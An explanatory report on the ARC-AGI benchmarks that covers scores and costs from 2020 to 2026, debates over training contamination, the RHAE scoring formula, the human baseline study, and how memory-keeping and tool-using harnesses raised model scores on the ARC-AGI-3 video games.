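In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 76% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set at an estimated $200 per puzzle, and 88% with far more computing power. It was the first system to pass the nominal human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without long written reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so written reasoning evidently lets models solve puzzles that they can't solve with a single quick answer. More writing isn't always necessary, though. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96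 tokens of reasoning, while the more deliberate Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

The ability to infer a rule from a few examples didn't transfer well to tasks that combine rules, as those in ARC-AGI-2 do. By May 2025, the public version of o3 had scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise.

### Loops that propose, check and revise

A reasoning model can misjudge whether its rule fits the examples, but ordinary software can check this exactly because the examples include the correct outputs. In a refinement loop, a language model proposes a rule, often as a short computer program. The software runs it on the example inputs and reports which output grids are wrong, and the model revises its proposal. Developers prepare the model and the software that runs the loop in advance, but the loop builds the solution to each puzzle during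 the test.

Chollet and colleagues verified a harness of this kind from the start-up Poetiq. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 by itself, at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54% with the harness, at $31 per puzzle. The model's weights were the same, so the extra 23 points came from computation on the test puzzles and from whatever puzzle-solving method Poetiq had built into the harness. That built-in method could matter, since the report describes the refinement harnesses of the time as specific to one kind of problem. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq later claimed 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but on the public set.

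Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training and long written reasoning as refinement loops too. Test-time training repeatedly improves a network's weights and long written reasoning repeatedly improves a piece of text, both guided by how well the current version fits the examples.

### Scores and costs

The table covers the main results from 2020 to 2026. A dash means there is no reported figure for that set or cost.

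| Date | System | Test set | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner (program search) | Private | 20% | – | – |
| Late 2024 | ARChitects, competition winner | Private | 53.5% | – | – |
| Late 2024 | MindsAI, top score but code not released | Private | 55.5% | – | – |
| Nov 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | Private | – | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Dec 2026 | Fields Model Initiative, competition winner | Private | – | 91.25% | – |
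| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, less computing | Semi-private | 76% | – | $200 |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview, more computing | Semi-private | 88% | – | $4,500 or $20,000 |
| May 2025 | o3, public version | Semi-private | 53% | 3% | – |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Semi-private | 90.5% | 54.2% | $11.64 (ARC-AGI-1) |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | Semi-private | – | 54% | $31 |
| By Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | 93.0% | 68.8% | $1.88 and $3.64 |
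| By Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Semi-private | 96.0% | 84.6% | $7.17 and $13.62 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 97.5% | 90.4% | – |

Chollet and colleagues estimate that o3 cost $20,000 per puzzle, while Vahdati and colleagues use $4,500. GPT-5.2 Pro did slightly better a year later for about 1/390 of the lower figure. The survey attributes most of that drop in cost to generating fewer parallel attempts at each puzzle, and only a small part to more efficient reasoning.

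The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports the July 2026 scores and says they matched the previous best results at slightly higher cost. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had also passed 90% on both sets, at a cost the commentator Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

Competition entries can spend at most $50 on 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the winning team's press release, reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system for the Fields Model Initiative scored 91.25% using open-source AI and no internet connection. Four teams passed the 85% target, which nobody had reached before. These December results undercut an argument available to Vahdati and colleagues in early 2026, when they could cite NVARC's 24% as a sign that commercial models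 were covering a weakness with spending. The rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* rank entries on the private set and within Kaggle's computing limits, so leaked test puzzles and unlimited spending are unlikely explanations for the winning score.

Whether people are still cheaper depends on how much their time costs. Vahdati and colleagues estimate that even the most efficient frontier models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort. But at the rates ARC Prize paid its volunteers, 2.3 minutes of work cost $3 or $4 before the bonus, about what Claude Opus 4.6 cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

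### The dense-coverage argument

ARC Prize thinks that recent scores overstate how well models adapt. It argues that because reasoning models can now solve puzzles that differ somewhat from anything in their training data, a developer can prepare a model for the hidden test puzzles by training it on similar ones, without seeing the test itself. The public and hidden puzzles follow the same design, and software can check solutions automatically, so developers can use the method described earlier and train a model on its own solutions to millions of generated puzzles. If these puzzles cover the space of possible rules densely enough, almost every test puzzle will closely resemble one the model has trained on.

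In the falling puzzle, such a model might already have practised on puzzles in which cells fall sideways, rise, stick to their neighbours or stack by colour. It would still have to work out which rule the examples showed, but "cells fall and stack" would be a familiar option, whereas a person with no such practice would have to think of that rule. Under Chollet's definition, the model would then show less intelligence than a person with the same score, because it needed far more experience to reach it.

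*ARC-AGI-3* says ARC Prize believes this has already happened to both sets of puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally". The evidence comes from ARC Prize's verification of Gemini 3. The prompt contained arrays of digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches how the ARC puzzles number their colours.

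The model is very unlikely to have guessed the colour by luck, since nothing about the digit 6 suggests magenta. This is good evidence that ARC material, including the colour code, was in its training data and that it recognised the type of test from the format of the digit grids.

Gemini 3 could have learned the colour code from the puzzles ARC Prize publishes for training alone, so the quotation isn't evidence that the model had stored any test answers. The quotation also doesn't show whether Gemini 3 had trained on a thousand ARC-like puzzles or ten million, and the argument depends on the number being closer to ten million. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the overlap was deliberate or measure how much it raised the scores. They also credit reasoning models with genuine progress.

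Two earlier results show that knowing the format isn't enough. The public version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same grids and colours. Whatever it had learned about ARC puzzles didn't let it combine several rules. Poetiq's loop also raised Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% without additional training. If the training data had covered the puzzles so densely that the model had little left to work out, the extra computation during the test should have raised its score much less.

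That second point is weaker for the models of 2026, which reach higher scores at a fraction of the cost. A model could solve the puzzles more cheaply because it has practised on very similar ones, or because it has become better at finding rules. The December competition doesn't separate these explanations either, because the type of puzzle is known even when the answers are kept private.

To separate them, researchers could test the same models on puzzles built on principles that no public collection contains, and see how far the scores fall. They would also need to test people on the new puzzles, to check that these weren't simply harder. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize similarly concludes that designers who want to test generalisation will have to make their private tests different in kind from any examples they publish.

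## How ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with people in unknown games

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to find out by playing what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. Unlike the earlier puzzles, whose examples contained all the evidence a solver needed, the games require the player to decide what evidence to collect, and using too many moves to collect it lowers the score. ARC Prize compares a system's moves with those of people who were also new to the game.

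### The games

Players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. They take one action, watch the picture change, and take another. Nothing moves between actions, so quick reflexes don't help. ARC Prize's documentation lists four direction keys, a fifth key whose effect varies (it might rotate or select an object), a click on any cell, an undo and a reset. Each game uses only some of these, and the interface shows which ones are available, but not which cells respond to a click.

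In an invented example of such a game, the first level might show a small blue square, a grey block and a yellow outline. The player presses "up" and the blue square moves, so it is probably the player's piece. When the square moves into the block, the block slides until it hits a wall. The outline is the same size as the block, which suggests that the goal is to get the block inside it. When the block stops there, the next level begins, and it might add a red strip that stops sliding blocks. *ARC-AGI-3* divides this work into four abilities: exploring, building a model of the environment, setting a goal, and planning how to reach it.

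The real games vary widely. In vc33, the player changes the volumes of objects until they reach marked heights, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes another game, tu93, as a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games have four-character names because a descriptive name could give away the goal. Like the earlier puzzles, they draw only on Core Knowledge, which here includes simple physics and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters or numbers, and the designers avoided conventions such as green for "go".

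Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. The designers avoided games that only scaled up a single mechanic, because a player who understood the first level would have little left to work out.

ARC Prize also had a test for whether two games were different enough. Suppose the program that solves one game is 100 lines long and the program that solves another is 120. If a single program of 110 lines or fewer can solve both, it is at least 50% shorter than the two programs together, and the games probably share too much. This gives a practical meaning to the distance between tasks, which Chollet's 2019 definition left uncomputable. But the test only compares games within the collection. It can't establish that a game is unlike the thousands of commercial games described in a language model's training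 data, so ARC Prize relies on its designers' judgement for that.

To check that luck wouldn't be enough to win, the designers ran programs that chose actions at random for up to a million steps. They aimed for levels that random play would win no more than once in 10,000 tries, although they allowed more lucky wins on tutorials. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

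ARC Prize published 25 of the games as a demonstration. The rest form a semi-private set and a private set of 55 games each, which it uses as it did the corresponding sets of earlier puzzles. Most of the mechanics in the private games don't appear in the public ones, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with those puzzles. It is unclear which games are harder, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly more difficult for people and machines, while ARC Prize's current testing policy states that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Human results on the public games therefore may not hold for the games ARC Prize uses to score commercial models.

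### How RHAE is calculated

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, starts with individual levels. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the system completes it in $a$ actions, its level score is:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A level the system doesn't complete scores zero. Levels are then weighted by their number, so the fifth counts five times as much as the first. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, the game score is:

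$$E = \min\left(\frac{1+2+\dots+k}{1+2+\dots+n},\ \ \frac{1\cdot S_1+2\cdot S_2+\dots+n\cdot S_n}{1+2+\dots+n}\right)$$

The first term is a ceiling, so a system cannot make up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently. The final score is the average over all games.

The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* differs slightly. It caps the ratio $h/a$ at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* resolves this discrepancy by squaring the ratio and limiting the level score to 115%.

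Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 moves. A system completes the first four in 8, 10, 20 and 40 moves and fails the fifth.

| Level | Weight | System's moves | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1.15 (capped from 1.56) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | not completed | 0 | 0 |
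| Total | 15 | | | 4.15 |

The game score is 4.15/15, or 27.7% (28.8% under the paper's formula). A system that completes four of the five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, and this one would have reached that score by playing levels 3 and 4 at the baseline. It lost 39 percentage points by playing those two levels slowly, more than the 33 it lost by failing the last level.

Similar RHAE scores can result from very different play. A system that completes every level in twice the baseline number of moves scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first two of five levels and then gets stuck scores 20%. Only the first has worked out the whole game, so judging whether a system understood the rules requires its completion record as well as its RHAE.

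ARC Prize also stops a system once it has used five times the typical human number of actions on a level, because a full test of a commercial model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn only 4%. That is true of the level itself, but a player has to finish one level to reach the next, so the cutoff also prevents a slow learner from doing well later in the game.

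### The human study

For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public came to a testing centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of participants as 486 and reports 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Nobody mentioned ARC Prize or AI testing to the participants. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and each participant tried about nine games. ARC Prize paid each person roughly $130, plus $5 for every game they finished.

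Each participant had one attempt at a game they had never seen. They could restart the current level but couldn't return to an earlier one. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes, and unsuccessful ones took 5.9.

ARC Prize counted only attempts of more than 30 actions. It also excluded a few participants who rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones. Both decisions are reasonable in a study of what people can do, but they remove some failures from the human results.

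About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When a game failed this test, its designer watched recordings of the attempts to see where players got stuck, then revised the game. In many games, six or more people finished every level.

A threshold of two testers still lets some very hard games through by luck. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* raises this problem for the earlier puzzles, which had a similar rule. If only one person in ten can finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers finish it is about 26%. The more such games the designers tested, the more they would have accepted.

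### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize claims that people can solve 100% of the games. As with ARC-AGI-2, this is true by construction and describes the testers as a group. The post's table of results for the 25 public games shows how often individuals succeeded. A play counts as a full solve if the person finished every level.

| Game | Levels | Plays | Full solves | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
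| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 46% |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| su15 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 23% |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 public games | 183 | 342 | 145 | 42% |

Across all the public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) were full solves. The game lp85 has far more plays than the others and lowers the figure slightly. Giving each game equal weight raises the average to 45%.

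Most people who failed to finish a game still learned a good deal about it. Only two of the 14 people who played bp35 finished all nine levels, but another eight completed at least six. In lf52, four people finished all ten levels and four more got stuck on the last. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 1,614 completed levels in the public games, a little under two-thirds of the levels that participants could have completed.

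None of these figures is an RHAE score, which also depends on the number of moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set. That is higher than the share of full solves because RHAE gives credit for partly finished games. OpenAI had a reason to look for a lower human figure, since it was arguing that the official test understated its model's ability. But *momom2's Shortform*, a critique of the benchmark, estimates 40% to 80%, based on values read off ARC Prize's graphs with the help of an AI model. Both estimates are rough, but they put the average person well below 100%.

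The average is so far below 100% partly because the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among only the people who completed it. On hard levels, those are the stronger players. In su15, at least ten of the 13 players completed the first level, but only three completed any level after the fourth. Those three therefore set the baseline for the last five levels, and a player who got stuck on level 5 scores zero on all five.

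A system that scores 100% has finished every game at roughly the pace of the typical person who could finish each level, which is a much stronger result than matching the average tester. If OpenAI's estimate is right, a system that scored 50% on the public games would be at about the average tester's level, even though its score would look like half of human performance.

### The baseline change of April 2026

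ARC Prize's original scoring rules were stricter. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize left out the best player to exclude freak results.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the new rules to 14 April. Under these rules, the baseline for a level is the median result among the people who completed it. When an even number of people complete the level, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two results, so with four people the third-best result is the baseline.

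If four people complete a level in 10, 12, 15 and 20 moves, the old rule sets the baseline at 12, and someone who needed 15 moves scores 64%. The new rule raises the baseline to 15, which brings that person's score to 100%.

ARC Prize gave luck as the reason. In at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one lucky run lowered the scores of everyone who had chosen differently. ARC Prize raised the cap to 115% because players who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could not make up for the weak level and still scored below 100%. Under the new cap, a player who takes 7% fewer moves than the baseline on the first four levels of a five-level game can take almost 20% more on the last and still score 100%.

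According to ARC Prize, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and machines. That is surprisingly little for people, since the choice of baseline greatly affects an ordinary player's score. But the old and new rules pick the same person as the baseline when only two or three people complete a level, which is common late in the harder games. In five of the 25 public games, three people or fewer finished the last level.

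The baseline is still higher than the fewest moves possible. *ARC-AGI-3* also records an "optimal" playthrough, an estimate of how many moves someone who already understands the game would need. The gap between this estimate and the best first attempts suggests how many moves even good players spend learning the rules.

### Objections to the squared penalty and the choice of players

ARC Prize launched the benchmark with the claim that people could solve 100% of the games while the best AI systems scored below 1%. momom2 calls this contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to produce the result it wanted. The two figures do measure different things, since the first is the share of games that at least two people could finish and the second is an average of efficiency scores. A fair comparison would use RHAE for both the systems and the average person. The human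 figure would then be closer to 48% on the public games, though the gap at launch would still have been very large.

The critique also objects that squaring punishes play below the human level for no good reason, and that weighting later levels more heavily makes the score informative only for systems already close to human performance. *ARC-AGI-3* defends squaring as a way to separate efficient learners from systems that try everything. Without it, a system that needed twice as many moves as the baseline would score 50%, which ARC Prize considers too generous. In the example above, removing the square would raise the score from 27.7% to 37.7%.

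Squaring is a choice about emphasis that no experiment can prove correct. It makes low scores hard to interpret, because a system that understands a game but explores inefficiently can score close to one that barely understands it. The same penalty applies to people, so someone who needs one and a half times the baseline number of moves scores 44% for the level. Squaring therefore biases the comparison between machines and people only if readers assume that people score 100%.

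The RHAE baseline comes from the middle finisher, and a system half as efficient as that person still earns a quarter of the marks, so the critique exaggerates in calling RHAE close to a yes-or-no test of whether a system matches the best human. But it is right that the score barely measures performance above the human baseline, because using 7% fewer moves than the baseline already earns the maximum for a level. It is also right that the baseline is noisy. When only two people finish a level, the slower one's move count becomes the baseline, and a different pair might have needed many more or many fewer moves.

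People who sign up for a paid study and travel to a testing centre may also differ from the general public. ARC Prize says it recruited people with a range of ages, incomes, jobs and levels of education, and didn't select them for skill at puzzles. This suggests it didn't test a group of experts, but it doesn't make the group a representative sample, and ARC Prize itself calls the panel small and uncontrolled. The payments, on the other hand, may have made the human baseline easier to match. The $5 bonus rewarded finishing a game but not saving moves, so participants had little financial reason to play as efficiently as they could.

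### Whether people and models play under equal conditions

ARC Prize states that people and AI systems received the same information. A short prompt told them that they were playing a game and should try to win, and they could see which actions were available. Neither group learned that this was an ARC test. OpenAI adds that models aren't told how they will be scored. An outside panel of three academics reviews ARC Prize's testing methods, but not individual results.

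People and models can receive the same information in very different forms. A person looks at a coloured picture and sees at once that a shape has moved. In the official test, a model receives the same picture as text, with a value for each of 4,096 cells, and has to work out that some of the cells form an object. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the format isn't what holds models back, because a model that had scored zero on one game scored 97% with a specially built harness. This shows that a model can get what it needs from the text with enough help, but the format could still put an unaided model at a disadvantage. The same harness also made no difference in another game.

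People and models also differ in memory, since a model retains only what its harness keeps. This affects scores so much that ARC Prize now reports results under two sets of conditions. Human participants played about nine games in a session, so by the last one they would have known that the first level is a tutorial and that new mechanics appear later, which the prompt doesn't mention. But people were also at a disadvantage, because they had no scratch pad and couldn't write code.

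The remaining objection is that RHAE doesn't measure thinking time, since it counts only actions that affect the game. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning or simulate a plan before each action without lowering its score. ARC Prize justifies this by arguing that the number of actions measures how much experience of a game a player needs, and that outside games each action can waste resources or do harm. It reports the cost of each test separately.

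Counting moves is a sensible way to judge on-the-fly reasoning, because a player who finds the rule after three moves has learned more from each one than a player who needs thirty, however long either of them thought. But the people who set the human baseline had a time limit and several more games to play. With a whole day and a notebook, they might have needed fewer moves. A machine that beats the baseline has therefore learned from fewer moves than people used in a few minutes of play, which is a narrower achievement than learning as well as people can.

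## Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory and tools

By that count, AI systems went from scoring near zero to beating the human baseline in under six months. When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another. Both tests used the same model weights, but their harnesses differed in what information they let the model retain.

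### Scores from March to November 2026

Scores rose slowly at first. Alberto reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then overtook it with 1.5%. From July onward, the table lists ARC Prize's own scores. The Standard harness is ARC Prize's common interface for all models, and the Provider Adapter uses memory features that a developer designed for its own model.

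| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not given | 72.4% |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Not given | 96.4% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 97.5% |
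| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not given | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not given | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | Not given | 100.0% |

The scores after early September come from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list that doesn't state which harness produced each score. It lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the model's adapter score, so the later figures are probably each model's best run and shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

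When Astra launched, many reports made a similar mistake by comparing its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had made this mistake too, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair comparison, which is still an eightfold rise in eight weeks.

Many models remain far behind. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% and 7.8% respectively. A model can therefore be good at inferring rules from examples that someone else chose and still do badly when it has to collect the evidence itself. However, Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 was partly due to its harness.

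### What each harness lets a model keep

Anything a model learns about a game's rules has to be in its context when it chooses the next move. In July, OpenAI described how the official harness handled this:

1. The harness sends the model the current board as text, along with a record of past moves and the brief notes that went with them.
2. The model reasons privately, then replies with an action and perhaps another note.
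3. The harness carries out the action. It keeps the move and the note but discards the private reasoning.
4. When the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest messages.

A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold only about 42 boards. Games can last much longer. For example, ARC Prize quotes a note by Astra from frame 708.

Suppose the model discovers on move 12 that a pushed block slides until it hits a wall, and plans to stop the block against the left wall. If it records only "pushed block left", it has to work out both the rule and the plan again on move 13. Writing down the rule would let the model use it on the next move, which is why ARC Prize describes the Standard harness as leaving the model to decide what to preserve.

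The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning in the conversation, in a form that OpenAI's model can use but ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, a step called compaction condenses it, so the model doesn't lose the oldest part entirely. The model therefore still has its plan for the block on move 13, and it should still have the rule about sliding on move 300 if compaction preserved it.

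### OpenAI's July experiment

OpenAI tested these two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol because it was puzzled by the model's low score. Sol had finished the commercial game *Pokémon FireRed* but could hardly get through small puzzle games. On the 25 public games, it scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. With the second setup, it also wrote about one-sixth as much text because it no longer had to reinterpret the game on every turn. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

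OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result. It reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so the contribution of each is unknown. But ARC Prize later ran its own tests of Astra on unpublished games and found a larger gain from similar settings.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored days earlier on the semi-private games. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 40.7% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI's settings therefore brought Sol close to Opus 5 but not ahead of it.

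### High scores with reasoning effort set to "none"

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning a model writes before it replies. In earlier OpenAI models, "none" meant that the model wrote no private reasoning, though it could still reason in its visible reply and use everything in its context. ARC Prize doesn't define the setting for Astra, so "none" may not mean exactly the same thing here.

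| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

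Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW concludes that the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. That is true of these scores, but they don't show that Astra solved the games without reasoning. It may have reasoned in its visible replies. A network can also do some planning internally without writing anything, as the Sokoban agents did.

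If "none" does switch off private reasoning, the adapter had no private reasoning to preserve in that run. The rise from 35.2% to 96.7% would then have to come from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation, probably through compaction. The record of moves and visible notes would therefore matter more than OpenAI suggests in its account of lost private thoughts.

The same interpretation might explain why Astra scored higher at "none" than at "low" in the Standard harness. A model that reasons in its visible reply keeps more of its reasoning than one whose private reasoning is discarded after every move. This is a guess, and with one score per setting, some of the difference could be due to chance.

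### How Astra played

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline, which represents the typical successful player, on 96.0% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. A system that tried every possibility couldn't have used so few moves. RHAE scores don't reflect most of this advantage because each level's score is capped.

Before launch, ARC Prize thought that machines might finish the games but would need many more moves than people. It now sees something closer to an all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has understood the mechanics plays about as efficiently as people do. Pan and colleagues' figures for the Standard harness partly fit this pattern. Astra scored 100% on 10 of the 25 public games and averaged 68.3% overall, so it averaged about 47% on the other 15. It seems to have understood parts of many games without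 finishing them, or to have finished them slowly.

Astra's notes show some of what it had inferred. In the game s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The 8 and the 10 stand for colours, and the plan lists the length changes in order. Another note matched each control to its click coordinates. In wa30, a single line recorded the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing.

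Nobody gave Astra this notation. The notes amount to a written world model, since they describe the objects, how the controls affect them and what should happen next. Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra and written equations for reflections, as The Decoder reported in July. ARC Prize found Astra's notes denser and more precise than those of other models. But ARC Prize chose the examples, and it didn't test whether altering the notes would change Astra's moves, as researchers had done with the plans inside Sokoban networks.

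Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human attempt at $12.78, plus $5 if the person finished the game. If people finished games at the 42% rate seen on the public games, each finished game would cost about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost per game.

ARC Prize also puts the cost of the electricity equivalent to a player's brain activity at 0.067 cents per game. Astra's cost includes much more than electricity, such as the chips it runs on, so the comparison with paid testers is more informative.

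### Harnesses with tools

The adapter gives a model better memory. Other harnesses let the model write and run programs, and some designers built theirs for particular games.

An early example was the Duke harness, which gave Claude Opus 4.6 tools to read files, search text and run commands. Its designers worked with a small set of public games. According to The Decoder, the harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% with or without it on another game, bp35, which people also found hard. ARC Prize used results like these to argue for keeping custom harnesses out of the official scores, because a harness can contain its designer's ideas about how to solve a particular type of game.

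PRO-LONG, a harness from a team that helped ARC Prize test the games early on, let Astra run its own code in an isolated workspace. Astra first wrote a program to find routes through tu93, the maze with guards and patrols. It then added combat rules, a model of how the patrols moved, and a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

Unlike the search program in the key-and-door game, Astra wrote its own simulator and a way to find errors in it. This nearly meets the full definition of on-the-fly reasoning, although ordinary software did much of the planning. ARC Prize attributes PRO-LONG results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no such tools.

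### The Algebraic World Model

Pan and colleagues' system goes further and forces the model to keep its theory of the game consistent with the evidence. The model, Claude Opus 5, writes each hypothesis about a game as a small Python program that can check a recorded move. The program returns TRUE if the move agrees with the hypothesis, FALSE if it contradicts it, and NA if the hypothesis doesn't apply. After each batch of moves, the software allows further play only if:

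$$v_c(x) \notin \{\text{FALSE}, \text{ERR}\} \quad \text{for every hypothesis } c \text{ and every recorded move } x$$

Here $v_c(x)$ is the result of checking move $x$ against hypothesis $c$, and ERR means the check crashed or timed out. In the key-and-door game, checking "the yellow key opens the door" would return FALSE after one failed attempt, and the model would have to revise or withdraw the hypothesis before its next move. Over the 25 public games, the system recorded 742 hypotheses and withdrew 143.

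The system then merges hypotheses that describe the same thing. In lp85, it replaced eleven hypotheses about four kinds of button with the single rule that pressing a button rearranges the tiles. Finally, it translates its rules into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the finished rules applied beyond the moves already seen. They froze the rules for lp85 and changed the layout of the tiles, and the rules predicted the next layout correctly in all 4,160 cases. In another game, ft09, they changed a mechanic so that each click altered 110 or 146 cells instead of 38. The frozen rules rejected all 4,031 of these moves as inconsistent with the original game. A player needs to detect such a change before adapting to it, but Pan and colleagues didn't test whether the system could work out the new rule.

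The system scored 99.9% on the public games, compared with 40.7% for Opus 5 in the official harness. Its officially recorded solutions took 7,448 moves, or 43% of the human baseline's 17,135. But it had already played 22 of the 25 games in earlier sessions that didn't count towards the score. Including those sessions, it made 24,604 moves, 44% more than the baseline. Action efficiency concerns a player's first encounter with a game, so the larger total is the right one to compare with the human baseline. By that measure, the system was less efficient than people.

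Pan and colleagues also tested Astra with coding tools on two levels that they had made impossible by setting the limit on moves or other resources just below the minimum needed to win. On one, Astra correctly called the level impossible but put that minimum at 22 instead of 19. Pan and colleagues' own system proved the level impossible and found the correct minimum. Astra's account of a game can be good enough to win but still miss a more efficient solution.

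### General tools and small open models

Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Opus 5 solved every level with a simpler harness that provided basic tools for searching files and running code. The harness saved each board to a log, and the model wrote scripts to study it. This is a company's claim about its own product. If the result holds up, Opus 5 needed somewhere to store and analyse its observations more than it needed hints about the games.

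Pan and colleagues' table lists two other code-running systems that scored 99% or more on the public games. It puts Astra's adapter run in the same category, but ARC Prize's description of the adapter mentions only retained reasoning and compaction, not code.

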